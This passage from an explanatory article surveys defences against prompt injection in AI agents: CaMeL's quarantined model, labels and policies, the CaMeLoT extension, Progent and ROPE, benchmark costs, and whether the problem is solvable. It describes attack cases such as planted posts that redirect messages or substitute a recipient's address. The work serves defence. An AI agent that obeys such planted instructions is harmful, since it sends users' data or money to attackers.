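An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages with labels, known in CaMeL as capabilities, that record where the messages came from and who may see them.

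For the second step, the interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract an email address. If someone has posted an instruction to send the whole channel to a stranger, it may change the quarantined model's output, but the interpreter only stores that output as a value. The privileged model never receives the post, and the program has no step that sends the channel anywhere.

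Before the third step, the interpreter runs a security policy, which is also ordinary code. The policy checks the tool, the address, the message and their labels, then allows or blocks the call.

The policy matters because fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the values used in them. An attacker could post in the channel that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model would then extract the attacker's address, and the program would send the message there without changing its steps. A policy that rejects recipients from untrusted sources would prevent this, but it would also block the message when the posted address was genuine. The developer could check the address against the company directory, ask the user to confirm it, or accept the risk.

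### What CaMeL guarantees

If the interpreter and policies are correct, outside text can't add a step to the program, and values from untrusted sources can't reach a tool in a way the policies forbid. This holds however persuasive the text is, because the protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. Ma and colleagues make the same point about CaMeL and ROPE, a similar system they tested. Rewording an attack doesn't help if the software checks only where a value came from.

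The guarantee leaves several things unprotected. If Marvin used CaMeL, a hostile email couldn't make it forward the mailbox, but could still make the quarantined model write a false summary. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it wouldn't protect someone who pasted in a passage containing a hidden instruction. A badly written policy can also let a harmful call through.

The software also has weaknesses. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible handling of data types and errors makes it difficult to give strong guarantees about information flow. It recommends replacing Python with a small language designed for security.

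Nikolaou and colleagues address another limit, which is that CaMeL checks one call at a time while the program is already running. In their example, a company's rule says that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from its incident response team. CaMeL might discover that the approval is missing only after a long investigation. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a map of all the paths it could take and checks the rules on every path before any tool runs. A rule for payments could be

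**AG**(send money → ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted))

where **AG** means "at every point on every path", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". A value is tainted if it came from an untrusted source or was worked out from one that did. If a path breaks the rule, the software describes it to the privileged model, which can try to write a better program. To keep the map finite, CaMeLoT treats the number of times a loop runs as unknown, so it will sometimes reject a program that would have been safe.

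### What CaMeL costs

Sources disagree about how much useful work CaMeL prevents. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it eliminates nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable number of tasks. Ma and colleagues also found it the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it lost the most tasks on four of the five models. Two filters in the same comparison lost at least a quarter of tasks on every model, so CaMeL must have lost at least that many on those four.

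Writing the policies also takes work, because each set of tools needs its own. For this reason, Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn, their second benchmark. They cite an earlier study in which CaMeL let through no attacks on AgentDyn but also completed no tasks with any model, so that result doesn't show that it can block attacks while the agent still does its job.

Less strict defences can let models complete more tasks. Progent has a language model list the permitted actions based on the user's request, then enforces the list with ordinary rules. ROPE blocks a sensitive call when a key value, such as the payee, came from untrusted text instead of the user. On AgentDojo, both reduced task completion by at most seven percentage points, and attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time for every type of request. Some of the researchers behind ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, so an independent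 test of ROPE would be useful. With Progent, both models completed fewer than 7% of tasks on AgentDyn, compared with 46.7% and 36.7% without a defence.

How well a defence works also depends on the agent's tools. Nguyen and colleagues adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that work by typing commands. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks on any of five models. With Progent, the attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, and the share of tasks GPT-4o mini completed fell from 54% to 17%.

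Those were simplified versions, and the researchers warn against applying the results to the full systems. But they ran into a real difficulty in checking typed commands. A policy can check who a money-transfer tool is paying, because the tool has a labelled field for the payee. A single typed command can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere, so checking it requires working out which of these it does.

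### Can anyone solve it?

OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's report on the Opus 5 release. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar view the same month. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that prevention is known to be impossible in the general case, although developers are getting much better at blocking attacks in specific cases.

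A reader challenged the first part of that claim in the comments, writing that the paper behind it was about jailbreaks and didn't prove that prompt injection is impossible to prevent. Models that process all input as one stream of tokens might always confuse some trusted and untrusted text, but a different kind of model might not.

Another commenter on Schneier's post defended the claim with an argument from cryptography. Two parties who share information can exchange messages that look random to anyone else, so an attacker could in principle send a model a message that no filter could interpret. This is a good argument against relying on filters, but it applies less well to a policy like ROPE's, which can block a payment because of where the payee's details came from, without interpreting the surrounding text.

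Layered defences can be justified without settling this. In 2025 Anthropic described prompt injection as far from solved, and said it aimed to build agents that can do valuable work without significant risk from it. By that standard, the drop from 406 successful browser attacks to one on Opus 4.8 is substantial progress, even though it doesn't show that the next attack will fail. A bank can likewise accept some payment fraud if it can limit and absorb the losses.

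That comparison requires estimating the losses, which is difficult when attackers adapt. Banks have years of records on fraud, while the best figures for agents come from tests that developers designed and ran themselves. One planted text can also affect every copy of a product that reads it, so the losses may occur all at once.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nobody has shown how to make a current model ignore every planted instruction, but ordinary code can reliably block a particular action, such as paying someone whose details came from an email. Such rules suit an agent with a narrow job, because its developer can list what it should never do. They are much harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because people buy one to handle tasks they haven't specified in advance.
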